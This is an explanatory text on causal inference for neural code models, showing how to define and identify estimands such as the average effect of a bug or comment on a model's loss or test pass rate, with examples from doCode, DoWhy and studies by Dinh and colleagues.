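# Identifying a causal estimand for a neural model's behaviour under code interventions

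## Neural code models, code interventions and causal estimands

A neural code model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to source code or generates it. Programmers use such models to finish half-written functions, repair faulty ones and write tests. Researchers often ask how one property of the code, such as a comment, a variable name or a bug, affects the model's output. To answer this causal question, they must first define the quantity they want to know, called the causal estimand. They must then show that the available data can determine it, which statisticians call identification.

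A programmer with an unfinished, slightly broken function might ask whether a bug in the given code makes a model predict the following code worse. Comparing the model's prediction errors on code with and without bugs doesn't settle this, because buggy code tends to differ from bug-free code in other ways too. For example, programmers have more chances to make mistakes in long, tangled functions, which may also be harder to predict even without bugs. A difference in prediction errors could come from the bugs, the complexity of the functions, or both.

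### How a code model scores code

A code model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as `return`, an opening bracket or a fragment of a variable name. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Multiplying these probabilities along a snippet gives the probability of the whole snippet. To generate code, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. (Models of the BERT family work a little differently: they fill in hidden tokens from the code on both sides.)

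The same probabilities can be used to score the model. Suppose the next two tokens in a file are `total` and `+`, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.22 and 2.30, and their mean, 1.26, is the cross-entropy loss on those two tokens, where lower is better. Researchers who care more about whether the code works have the model complete programs, run them and record the share that pass their tests.

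### Code interventions

A code intervention sets a property of the model's input code to a chosen value. This property is the treatment, T. For the bug question, T = 1 if the code contains the bug and T = 0 otherwise. The outcome, Y, is the model's measured behaviour, such as a loss or a pass rate.

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) carried out an intervention of this kind. They took correct solutions to short Python exercises and replaced an operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They kept only the changes that made the program fail a test, then cut the solution off at a line below the change. Cutting the original solution at the same line gave them 1,896 pairs of beginnings, each differing in one operator. On average, 54.9% of the completions by CodeGen-2B-mono, a small open model of the time,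 passed the tests when the beginning was clean, and 3.1% when it was buggy. With no partial solution, 9.3% passed. Some of the drop between clean and buggy beginnings has little to do with how well the model predicts, because the bug stays in the finished program and the completion has to work around it.

A study with a similar-sounding question can lack an intervention. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took real Java bugs with known fixes, gave several models the code above the faulty line and had them write that line. GPT-4 got 12.27% right, against 29.85% on normal code. The researchers did not set any variable in this comparison, and lines where programmers once went wrong are an unusual selection that may simply be harder for both people and models. The code given to the models also stopped before the faulty line, so the comparison is informative about where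 models fail but gives almost no information about how a bug in the given code affects them.

Even a clean edit leaves some doubt about what the researcher has changed. *Compared to What?* (2026), which studies edits to ordinary prompts, distinguishes the replaced tokens, which are unambiguous, from the less certain change in meaning that results. Word choice, syntax and token statistics all change along with the attribute the researcher meant to change. In code, swapping a plus for a minus introduces a bug but may also put an unusual token in that position, and the model could be responding to either.

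### Finding a bug and putting one in

Saying exactly what "setting" means takes a second kind of model, one that describes how the variables get their values. In the definition that Xia, Lee and colleagues, in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, use, a structural causal model consists of the variables of interest, some background factors U that the model leaves unexplained, a function that determines each variable, and a probability distribution over U. Let Z stand for the complexity of the code. A structural causal model for the bug question could then be

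```
Z := f_Z(U_Z)
T := f_T(Z, U_T)
Y := f_Y(T, Z, U_Y)
```

The lines work like assignments in a program. Complexity helps determine whether there is a bug, and both help determine the loss, but the loss does not affect whether there is a bug. The neural code model is part of f_Y.

*Causal inference in statistics* uses Judea Pearl's notation do(T = 1) for the intervention that sets T to 1. This intervention replaces the second line with T := 1 and leaves the other lines unchanged. The value Y then takes for a given snippet is the potential outcome Y(1), and do(T = 0) gives Y(0) in the same way. The distribution p(Y | do(T = 1)) is therefore the distribution of Y(1) over the population.

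The distribution of Y under an intervention that sets T = 1 can differ from the distribution of Y among snippets that happen to have T = 1. In an invented corpus, half the snippets are complex and half are simple. Bugs occur in 80% of the complex snippets and 20% of the simple ones. The code model's loss averages 1.2 on complex code and 0.8 on simple code, and bugs have no effect on the loss.

| Snippets | Share that is complex | Mean loss |
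|---|---|---|
| Found with a bug (T = 1) | 80% | 1.12 |
| Found without a bug (T = 0) | 20% | 0.88 |
| Whole corpus with a bug put in, do(T = 1) | 50% | 1.00 |
| Whole corpus with no bugs, do(T = 0) | 50% | 1.00 |

Conditioning on T = 1 selects mostly complex snippets, while the intervention keeps the corpus's full mix of complex and simple code. So p(Y | T) shows a gap of 0.24 and p(Y | do(T)) shows none. Complexity is a confounder here because it affects both treatment and outcome. With different numbers, the same mechanism could hide a real effect. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe this problem in software that routes each query to one of several language models. If the harder queries go to the larger model, the logs can make that model look worse than it is.

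### The average treatment effect

The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the effect of the bug on one snippet. Researchers usually cannot observe it, because a snippet appears either with the bug or without it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the notation to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments and Donald Rubin's 1974 extension of it to non-experimental data. They describe the problem as one of missing data, since every unit lacks at least one potential outcome. The problem is less severe for code models, because a researcher can run the same frozen model on a second version of the snippet. That helps only if a second version exists that differs in the bug and in nothing else that matters.

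Most studies aim at an average. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over a stated population. With loss as the outcome, a positive ATE means that bugs make the predictions worse. In the invented corpus the ATE is zero. The population is part of the definition, and a bug may well do more harm in short Python exercises than in large Java projects, even with the same code model and the same kind of bug.

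People use "effect" loosely for several different things involved in getting from a question to a numerical answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, and an estimator as a procedure that approximates it from data. It helps to distinguish estimands whose definitions mention interventions from those defined only in terms of observable data.

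| Term | Meaning | Example for the bug question |
|---|---|---|
| Causal estimand | The causal quantity to learn | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] over the whole corpus, with loss as Y |
| Statistical estimand | An expression in observable data that equals the causal estimand if the assumptions hold | The gap in mean loss between buggy and bug-free snippets of equal complexity, averaged over the corpus's mix of complexity |
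| Estimator | A rule that turns a sample into a number | Sort the sampled snippets by complexity, subtract the sample means within each class, weight by class size |
| Estimate | The number | 0.02, from one sample of 2,000 snippets |

The statistical estimand in the table comes from back-door adjustment, one of several ways to connect a causal model to observable data. The estimate of 0.02 differs from the true value of zero because of sampling noise, which a larger sample would reduce. If a researcher forgot to adjust for complexity, the statistical estimand would be the unadjusted difference between the two groups, 0.24, and a larger sample would bring the estimate closer to 0.24 rather than zero.

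Joshi and colleagues find the same mistake in research on the inner workings of language models. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's internal activations, and its estimand is an association. Researchers then cite the probe's accuracy as evidence that the concept controls the network's behaviour, which is a claim about interventions and needs a different estimand.

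### Identification, and why more data cannot replace it

Identification is the proof that, under stated assumptions, the distribution of the observable data fixes the value of the causal estimand. *Do-calculus enables estimation of causal effects in partially observed biomolecular pathways* formally defines an effect as identifiable from a causal graph (a diagram of which variables directly affect which) and a data distribution if every causal model consistent with both gives the same value for the effect. Two models that share the graph and the data distribution but give different values are therefore enough to show that the effect is not identifiable.

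Such pairs are easy to build. Let U be a fair coin toss, let T = 1 mean that the given code has a bug, and let Y = 1 mean that the code model's completion fails.

```
Model A:   T := U    Y := T
Model B:   T := U    Y := U
```

Models A and B produce identical data, in which half of the snippets have both a bug and a failed completion and the other half have neither. In model A the bug causes the failure, so removing it would prevent every failure, and the ATE is 1. In model B a hidden feature of the code, perhaps its complexity, causes the bug and the failure separately, so removing the bug would not prevent any failures and the ATE is 0.

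With a million more snippets, the researcher could estimate the fifty-fifty split to several decimals but still couldn't tell model A from model B. One way to distinguish them is to intervene, adding or removing bugs according to a separate coin toss, and check whether the failures follow. Another is to assume that bug and failure share no hidden cause. This assumption rules out model B and makes the effect identifiable, with a value of 1. However, the data don't test the assumption, and if it is false, the proof is still valid but its answer is wrong.

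Xia and colleagues prove that this behaviour extends beyond toy examples and that a flexible learner cannot avoid it by itself. They study neural causal models, which are networks built to act as structural causal models (they abbreviate the name to NCM, which is also the abbreviation for neural code models). These networks can represent any structural causal model. Yet for almost every true model, in a precise mathematical sense, some network reproduces all the observational data but differs from the true model on the effects of interventions. More expressive power does not help, because that network already fits the data perfectly.

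According to Pearl, the influence of a causal assumption stays substantial at any sample size, whereas the influence of a Bayesian prior about a parameter tends to fade as the sample grows. Frauen and colleagues give an example close to everyday practice with language models, in which a team has no unbiased human labels and scores outputs with an automated judge that favours long answers. The effect of a design change on what users get out of the system is then not identifiable from the scores, and judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

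Sharma and Kiciman (2020) separate identification from estimation in *DoWhy*, their open-source Python library for causal analysis. Once the causal model is in place, they treat identification as a causal problem and estimation as a purely statistical one, for which any suitable estimator will do. The analyst follows four steps: model, identify, estimate and refute, the last being a set of checks meant to expose errors in the result.

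### doCode

doCode is the best-developed attempt to apply this sequence to code models. It explains a trained model's predictions through the effects of interventions on the model's input or settings. It began at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, where an early project page, *doCode*, promised a causal understanding of language models for code generation. Palacio, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, then presented it as two main components, a causal graph and an inference mechanism, with no separate step for identification. A later revision added that step, and the paper later appeared in IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering. In the revised method, the researcher first models the problem by drawing a graph of treatment, outcome and confounders such as lines of code. The researcher then identifies the estimand from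 the graph, estimates the effect, and validates the result by running refutation tests on the estimate and checking the graph against correlations in the data. The graphs, the do-operator and the adjustment formula come from Pearl. The four steps come from DoWhy, with the last one broadened to include the check of the graph, and doCode uses the DoWhy library to look for estimands and compute estimates. The revised paper covers identification briefly. It names the criteria that can justify an estimand, gives the adjustment formula, and refers the reader to textbooks for the mathematical details of the criteria, which it declares out of scope.

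## Turning a question about a model into a target quantity

"Does a bug make the model predict worse?" is too loose to be an estimand because it doesn't specify which code, which bugs, what counts as worse or which cases to average over. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, written for social scientists, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to specify such things first, in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* restates the two components of their "theoretical estimand" as a quantity defined for each unit and a target population of units. Researchers then define an "empirical estimand", which involves only observable data, and finally choose a strategy for estimating it. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* applies the same three steps to tests of predictive models. For a causal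 question, the theoretical estimand is the causal estimand and the empirical estimand is the statistical one.

Drug regulators use a longer checklist, which according to *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* consists of the treatment, the target population, the outcome, the population-level summary and a strategy for intercurrent events. Intercurrent events, such as a patient switching drugs, happen after treatment starts and interfere with the outcome. With code models, the nearest equivalent is a completion that hits the length limit before it finishes. If the researcher counts it as a failure, a bug that only makes the model write longer code will appear to make its code worse.

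Software does not complete the definition of the target quantity. *Causal clarity in statistical software* points out that users of an estimation function must supply an outcome, an exposure and an adjustment set, but that nobody can infer the target population or the precise exposure from these inputs. For example, DoWhy, the library behind doCode, accepts a column of zeros and ones labelled "buggy" regardless of which kinds of bug the ones represent.

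### Units, population and treatment values

The unit is whatever receives one value of the treatment. In doCode it is a snippet, usually a single Java method. A unit could also be a programming task or a whole repository. For example, a naming convention used throughout a project is a property of the repository, so a study of its effect needs many repositories.

When units are nested, the weighting matters. Several of the 1,896 pairs that Dinh and colleagues built come from the same exercise, so they average within each exercise and then across exercises. Suppose one exercise supplies nine pairs in which the bug lowers the model's score by 10 percentage points, and another supplies a single pair in which it lowers the score by 50. The mean over pairs is 14 points and the mean over exercises is 30. Both are correct, but they are effects for different populations.

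The population also depends on how researchers collect the pairs. The exercises come from the HumanEval benchmark, but only solutions with a suitable operator qualify. These solutions average 8.2 lines, against 2.9 for the rest. Dinh and colleagues built a second dataset from rejected and accepted submissions to programming contests, and cut it from 492 pairs to 292 by hand. They dropped 141 because the rejected half contained no control flow or output, so a completion could ignore it. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to be hard, but it also removes cases where the bug probably does little harm, so the average effect in the remaining pairs is likely to be larger than in contest submissions generally.

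A researcher may care only about code that already has bugs. The average effect on the treated is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

In the invented corpus, half the snippets are complex, and bugs appear in 80% of the complex snippets and 20% of the simple ones. Suppose a bug now raises the loss by 0.3 on complex code and by 0.1 on simple code. These are conditional effects, meaning averages within a class of snippets. The ATE is 0.20. The effect on the treated is 0.26, because most buggy snippets are complex, and the effect on the untreated is 0.14. The contest dataset is closer to an effect on the treated, since it starts from programs that really had bugs. The HumanEval dataset is closer to an effect on the untreated, since it puts bugs into correct programs.

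Both treatment values, including the baseline, need a definition. Palacio and colleagues code buggy methods as T = 0 and fixed ones as T = 1, so their ATE of −0.0003 on the loss of one small network means the loss is very slightly lower on fixed code. In another of their experiments, a BERT-type model fills in hidden tokens. The treatment hides tokens of one syntactic type, and the baseline hides a similar number of random tokens. The effect therefore compares hiding loops, for example, with hiding a similar number of arbitrary tokens. If the baseline hid nothing, the effect would also include the effect of removing text.

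The definition of the bug should also specify its location. In the HumanEval pairs, the model did relatively well when the bug was on or near the last line before the cut. "One reversed operator" therefore covers many versions of the treatment, and the estimand needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Four kinds of outcome

**Cross-entropy** can be computed on a fixed text without generating code. Palacio and colleagues use it to summarize performance over a whole sequence. Their formula sums the token losses without dividing by the number of tokens, so a long method would score worse than a short one of equal difficulty. On their bug dataset, the loss correlates with the number of tokens at 0.87 or 0.88 for two of the three models and at 0.36 for the third. Long methods might also be harder to predict, but a researcher who wants to separate length from difficulty should use the mean loss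 per token.

**Next-token probability** is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. doCode averages it over groups of tokens. The loss is computed from the same probabilities, but the two averages can move in conflicting directions. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and after an edit the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.15. The mean probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, which looks like an improvement, but the mean loss also rises, from 0.69 to 0.97, because the logarithm heavily penalizes the drop to 0.15.

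**Similarity to a reference** compares generated code with a known answer. Palacio and colleagues score similarity from 0 to 1 by comparing the types of node in the two programs' syntax trees, which represent their grammatical structure. Guo and colleagues compare each completed line with both the correct line and the historical buggy one. GPT-4o's completions match or come close to the correct line in 32.42% of cases, and reproduce the old bug exactly in 27.84%. With only the correct line as a reference, these copied bugs would be hard to tell from near misses, since a bug and its fix often differ by a token or two.

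**Tests passed** measures whether the finished program works. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), a study of bugs that arise when code moves to a new context, uses tests and also checks whether the repaired part of the syntax tree exactly matches the reference solution. These measures can disagree, because a correct repair written differently from the reference fails the match, and a program with a perfect repair can fail its tests if there is a mistake elsewhere.

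Dinh and colleagues reject matching altogether, partly because a buggy beginning has no reference completion. This is a problem with the estimand itself, because Y(1) is undefined if the outcome is similarity to the right answer and there is no right answer under T = 1.

Test pass rates also reflect any bug left in the given code, because the tests run the whole program. When Dinh and colleagues took the completions CodeGen-2B-mono had written after buggy beginnings and attached them to the clean beginnings, the pass rate rose from 3.1% to 40.8%, compared with 54.9% for completions written after clean beginnings. Removing the bug from the scored program therefore recovered about 38 of the 52 points lost, without changing the completions. Even the remaining 14 points don't purely measure worse prediction, since a completion that works around a bug may fail once the bug is gone. In the contest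 dataset, the same swap raised the pass rate only from 4.3% to 4.6%, perhaps because its bugs involve more than a single operator and the completions depend more on the code around them.

In 90% of the cases where the model succeeded after the clean beginning and failed after the buggy one, its most frequent completion was the same for both. The bug would therefore have a small effect if the outcome were how often the most frequent completion changes, but it has a very large effect on the share of programs that work.

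### Which tokens count

Defining a loss also requires specifying which tokens it covers. For example, a researcher might add a 20-token comment to a snippet of 50 code tokens whose mean loss is 2.0 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The comment tokens average 4.0 nats because comments are free-form English and hard to predict. But the comment explains what the code does, so the mean loss on the code tokens falls to 1.9 nats.

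| Tokens scored | Without the comment | With the comment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 code tokens | 2.0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| The whole text | 2.0 | (50 × 1.9 + 20 × 4.0) / 70 = 2.5 | +0.5 |

The loss over the whole text rises even though the comment helps the model predict the code. The +0.5 correctly measures how predictable the commented file is as a whole, but it has the wrong sign as a measure of whether comments help with code.

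The same difficulty is harder to see with buggy and fixed files, because the texts are nearly the same length. Dinh and colleagues give an example in which a reversed operator has a probability of 0.01 where the original would have had 0.95. The loss on that token rises from 0.05 to 4.61, which raises the mean loss over a 50-token snippet by 0.09 even if the bug affects no other prediction. They also observe that most of the correct code has a lower perplexity (the exponential of the mean loss) than its buggy counterpart. This suggests that the model assigns bugs low probability, which is useful for locating them, but it doesn't show whether a bug harms the model's predictions of what follows.

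When T goes from buggy to fixed, the whole-method loss in doCode mixes the effects of two changes, one in the code given to the model and one in the text on which it is scored. For instance, a repair that adds a null check adds tokens that may be easy or hard to predict, and their loss could hide or exaggerate any change in the loss on the rest of the method.

The remedy is to score only tokens that appear in both versions. For a left-to-right model, it also helps to leave out the tokens before the edit. Their context is identical in both versions, so their loss can't change, and including them dilutes the average effect. If 40 of 50 shared tokens come before the bug, the average effect over all 50 is a fifth of the average over the ten after it.

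Fixing the tokens doesn't settle what counts as a good score. After a bug, the original continuation may no longer be the right one, and a model that predicts it as confidently as before may have missed the bug. Dinh and colleagues contrast this with studies of harmless edits, where the concern is that models react too much rather than too little. A zero effect on the loss therefore doesn't show that the model handles bugs well.

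### Grouping tokens into syntax categories

Between single tokens and whole methods, doCode groups tokens into categories that programmers recognize, such as loops, conditionals, operators, data types and "blocks" (brackets, parentheses and semicolons). The outcome for a category is the average next-token probability over its tokens. For Java, Palacio and colleagues built the categories from keyword lists in the official documentation. For Python, they used the 196 node types in a standard grammar, so each token belongs to a part of the syntax tree.

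This step is part of defining the outcome, because each category has its own estimand. A comment might make operators easier to predict and brackets harder. An average over all tokens would then mainly reflect the most common category, which is blocks in the Java datasets.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, sometimes cuts a keyword in two or merges several keywords into one token. A token may also belong to more than one node of the syntax tree. The Java scheme puts each token in a single category, while the Python scheme allows overlaps. Two researchers with different rules for assigning tokens to categories could get different effects for "loops" from the same model outputs.

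Measuring the outcome by token category also changes the population. The effect on loop tokens is an average over only the methods that contain a loop, because the outcome is undefined for the others. If the treatment adds or removes a loop, the outcome may exist under one treatment value but not the other. A researcher can avoid this by first choosing tokens common to both versions and then sorting them into categories.

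When Palacio and colleagues checked their categories on the bug dataset, the category GPT-2 predicted best had a median normalized probability of only 0.09, and another had 0.01. A probability that starts at 0.01 cannot fall by more than 0.01, so an ATE in the third decimal place may be a large part of the possible decrease.

### Randomness in the completions

When the outcome depends on generated code, the same model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next with the same input. Programmers of such systems control this mainly through the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more or less random. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. The potential outcome for unit i is then best defined as an average over completions:

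Yᵢ(t) = E_c[pass(xᵢ(t) + c)]

Here xᵢ(t) is the given code under treatment t, c is a completion drawn from the model at stated settings, and pass equals 1 if the combined program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The ATE adds an outer average over units. Dinh and colleagues approximate the inner average with 100 completions per input, at a temperature of 0.6 for the CodeGen models. Guo and colleagues repeat each run five times. More repetitions make the estimate less noisy but do not change the estimand.

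Changing the temperature changes the estimand. Suppose success on a task depends on one token, and a bug lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6. At temperature 0, the model still picks the right token every time, so the bug has no effect on the pass rate. At temperature 1, where the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, the pass rate falls by 30 percentage points.

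The number of attempts allowed matters as well. A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k completions passes. If c of n sampled completions pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k completions that contain only failures, and for k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If a bug lowers the chance of success per attempt from 50% to 10%, pass@1 falls by 40 points. With ten independent attempts, pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 65.1%, and with a hundred the effect all but disappears. *Coding in a Bubble?* uses k = 1, partly because developers typically consider only the first suggestion.

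The inner average also limits what we can claim from a study. Joshi and colleagues separate claims about average changes over a set of prompts from counterfactual claims about a single case. If a model's completions for one input pass half the time with the bug and half the time without it, the effect on that input is zero, but we still can't tell whether a particular failed completion would have passed without the bug.

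A loss on fixed tokens involves no sampling, so it needs no inner average. Whether or not the outcome involves sampling, it describes only one model, and the estimand should specify the exact release. A claim about an architecture would need a further average over training runs, since two runs of the same recipe produce different networks.

### The bug question in full

The bug question can be turned into two estimands, because "predict the following code worse" could refer to the probabilities the model gives to the original code or to the programs it produces. Dinh and colleagues measured something close to the second.

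| Component | Loss version | Tests version |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One HumanEval exercise | The same |
| Population | Exercises whose reference solution has an operator that can be reversed to make a test fail, each with equal weight | The same |
| T = 1 | The solution up to a cut, with one such operator above the cut reversed; operator and cut drawn at random from those eligible | The same |
| T = 0 | The original solution up to the same cut | The same |
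| Outcome | Mean loss, in nats, on the original tokens after the cut | Probability that beginning and completion together pass all tests |
| Model and settings | CodeGen-2B-mono, released weights | The same, at temperature 0.6, with unfinished completions counted as failures |
| Summary | Mean difference | Mean difference |

In symbols, the loss version is

ATE = Eᵢ[Lᵢ(1) − Lᵢ(0)]

Lᵢ(t) = −(1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ln P(wᵢⱼ | xᵢ(t), wᵢ₁, …, wᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

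where wᵢ₁ to wᵢₙ are the nᵢ original tokens after the cut and Eᵢ averages over exercises, with the random choice of operator and cut inside each exercise. Only xᵢ(t) changes with the treatment. The tests version replaces Lᵢ(t) with the average over completions, Yᵢ(t). A positive effect means harm in the first version and benefit in the second.

### Differences and ratios

The ATE is the difference between two means, but a researcher could also report their ratio, which can give a very different impression of the effect. In a medical example from *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023), a drug for high blood pressure multiplies the risk of a stroke by 0.6 both in patients with a risk of 20% and in patients with a risk of 1.5%. The absolute reduction is 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 percentage points in the second.

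A ratio depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In the HumanEval experiment, the bug divides the pass rate by almost 18 but only about doubles the failure rate. The difference is 51.8 points either way, apart from its sign. Colnet and colleagues also note that the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, but the mean of the ratios generally doesn't equal the ratio of the means. If one snippet's pass rate goes from 0.8 to 0.4 and another's stays at 0.1, the ratio of the means is 0.56 and the mean of the ratios is 0.75. If the model never solves a snippet even without the bug, the ratio for that snippet is undefined.

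### Comparing effects across models

The choice between differences and ratios matters most when researchers rank models. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of language models' written reasoning with random content and measured the fall in accuracy. An intervention that lowers one model's accuracy from 0.9 to 0 and another's from 0.7 to 0 has completely disrupted both, yet the ATEs are 0.9 and 0.7. Fu and colleagues therefore divide each ATE by the largest possible effect and call the result the relative ATE.

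On ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, the adjustment reverses the order of two models. Random reasoning steps lower GPT-4's accuracy from 0.708 to 0.626 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.893 to 0.793. The raw falls are 0.082 and 0.100, so DeepSeek-R1 seems to depend more on its written steps, but the relative falls are 11.6% and 11.2%. With 600 questions, a gap that small is weak evidence of which model depends more, but DeepSeek-R1 no longer appears more dependent.

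The relative ATE also depends on which accuracy counts as the worst possible. The published percentages use zero, but the questions are multiple choice, so a model that guesses gets some of them right. If guessing scored one in three, the largest possible falls in accuracy would be 0.375 and 0.560, and the relative effects would be 22% and 18%. Fu and colleagues also warn that the relative ATE is not comparable across different methods of intervention.

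The results of Dinh and colleagues show the same reversal for code. These are the pass rates of three CodeGen models on the HumanEval pairs:

| Parameters | Clean beginning | Buggy beginning | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 43.0% | 0.7% | 42.3 | 98.4% |
| 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 51.8 | 94.4% |
| 16 billion | 68.9% | 4.4% | 64.5 | 93.6% |

The largest model loses the most points when the code has bugs, but the smallest share of its score on clean code. All three models score near zero on buggy code, so the number of points each one loses mostly reflects its score on clean code.

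Losses raise a different problem. Models with different tokenizers divide the same code into different tokens, so mean loss per token has a different unit for each model. Dividing the total loss on the same text by its number of characters puts the models on a common scale, though their baseline losses can still differ. For any outcome, reporting the two means, E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)], alongside the ATE lets readers calculate the ratio or the share lost.

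## Drawing the causal graph behind the code and the model's score

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. For the bug question, the graph starts with an arrow from T, the bug, to Y, the loss. Each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. By convention, researchers leave out background factors that affect only one variable. If an unmeasured factor affects two, they draw it as its own node or as a dashed double-headed arrow between them. The graph has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

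A good first step is to draw the causes of the treatment, T. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) defines a back-door path as a confounding path that begins with an arrow into the treatment. If the graph has no arrows into T, it has no back-door paths and therefore no confounding.

### How the treatment got its value

In code from repositories, the treatment T depends on the programmers and their projects. Complex methods, inexperience and deadlines can all lead to bugs, so the graph has many arrows into T, some from variables nobody recorded. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalSE, a successor to doCode for software research in general, and gives developer experience and organizational culture as examples of hidden confounders.

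Once the model's weights are frozen, such factors can affect the loss only through the text, because the software computes the loss from the text and the weights alone. For example, an inexperienced programmer may write more bugs and also choose more confusing names, but the names are part of the text. Paired edits therefore block all of these paths, because the researcher changes the bug and keeps the rest of the text the same.

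The age of the code is a less obvious confounder. Older code is more likely to be in the model's training data, which lowers the loss, and programmers have had longer to fix its bugs. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues reduce the overlap between test and training code by testing GPT-3, whose training data reportedly ended in 2021, on code committed in 2022.

When researchers edit the code themselves, their procedure sets the treatment T. If a coin toss decides which snippets get a bug, the graph has no arrow from any property of the snippets to T. However, the editing rule can reintroduce one. A tool that reverses operators can't put a bug into a snippet without operators. If the researchers then count that snippet as clean, the clean group will contain too much simple code, and complexity is a confounder again. Dropping such snippets before the coin toss prevents this, but the estimated effect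 then applies only to snippets the tool can edit.

CausalSE's case study compares three prompt templates. It starts from about 2,900 snippets and ends with 8,770 data points, so every snippet apparently went through every template. Code length and complexity then have the same distribution under each template and can't affect which template a snippet gets, although the study treats them as confounders.

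Researchers also set model properties such as depth. Palacio and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 6, 12 and 24 layers. They found that depth correlated strongly with some token probabilities but had small estimated effects on them, and suggested that the size of the methods being scored was a confounder that could explain the gap. But if all three networks score the same methods, method size can affect the score but not the depth, so it would not confound them. Other settings that a researcher changes along with depth, such as the learning rate, are better candidates. A deeper network might also train for longer, because Palacio and colleagues stopped training once the loss failed to improve by at least 0.01 over five passes through the data. Any resulting change in the score would be part of the effect of depth.

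### Treatments in the training data

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more comments in the training data make a model better at predicting commented code. They can't find out by comparing existing models, because training sets with more comments also come from different projects and languages.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, studied this problem with artificial languages that they could control completely. Each language comes from a probabilistic automaton, a simple machine that moves at random between states and writes a symbol with each move. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) on the resulting strings. They then measured how the number of times one part of the automaton occurred in the training set affected how well the network learned that part. Their causal graph has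 four nodes:

```
automaton → dataset → trained model → performance
automaton → performance
```

The automaton is a confounder because it affects both how often the part occurs and how hard the part is to learn. If a researcher generates ordinary datasets and sorts them by count, each count has a different mix of automata. This conditions on the count and gives P(performance | count). To intervene on the count, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues developed an algorithm that draws a dataset with exactly the chosen count from a given automaton. They can then use the same mix of automata at every count, which gives P(performance | do(count)).

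The two methods gave opposite results at low counts. In an experiment with random 50-state automata, the error on a symbol fell under the intervention as the symbol became more frequent. In ordinary datasets, the error rose until about 250 occurrences, then fell. Automata that naturally produce few occurrences of the symbol are easier to learn, so scarce data appeared to reduce the error.

The intervention does not isolate the count completely. Strings that visit one state more often may also be longer, so the measured effect includes the effects of any other properties that change with the count in that automaton. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that applying the method to natural language would require approximate labels. Code is easier to label because a parser can count comments or loops exactly, but a researcher would still have to assemble many training sets and train a new model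 on each.

### The roles of other variables

Variables other than T and Y can play several roles in a graph.

| Role | Pattern | Example in code |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | T ← Z → Y | Complexity, if complex methods have more bugs and are harder to predict |
| Mediator | T → M → Y | Length of the text, if the treatment is deleting comments |
| Collider | T → C ← Y | Whether a review tool flags a method, if it looks for both bugs and high loss |
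| Instrument | I → T → Y, with no other open path from I to Y | A release deadline, if it leads to bugs and changes nothing else in the code |
| Effect modifier | The effect of T on Y depends on its value | Programming language, if a bug does more harm in Java than in Python |

Instruments are hard to find. A deadline, for example, probably also leads to hastily chosen names and missing comments, which would give it a second path to the loss. The number of tokens, which doCode uses as an instrument in two experiments, has a similar problem because length can affect the loss directly.

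A causal graph has no special pattern of arrows for effect modifiers, because it makes no assumptions about how the causes of a variable combine. In an earlier example, a bug raised the loss more on complex code than on simple code, so complexity was an effect modifier as well as a confounder. Palacio and colleagues use the term more loosely for any variable that affects only the outcome. CausalSE's case study includes the number of words in the generated code among its "effect modifiers". The treatment, the prompt template, can change that number, so adjusting for the number could remove part of the effect.

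### Length as a confounder and as a mediator

A variable's role in the graph depends on the causal question. Palacio and colleagues treat measures of code size as confounders, since more code tends to have more bugs. The graph for the bug question therefore contains T ← length → Y, and comparing methods of equal length blocks this path.

If the treatment is deleting comments, the arrow between T and length points the other way, giving T → length → Y. Palacio and colleagues adjusted inputs to 300 tokens, so in a long method a comment can push code out of the input. Suppose that deleting the comments lowers the loss by 0.10 because more code fits, and raises it by 0.04 because the explanations are gone. The total effect is −0.06. A researcher who adjusts for length removes the 0.10 reduction and gets +0.04 at best, which would wrongly suggest that deleting comments makes predictions worse overall.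 Cinelli and colleagues call this overcontrol bias.

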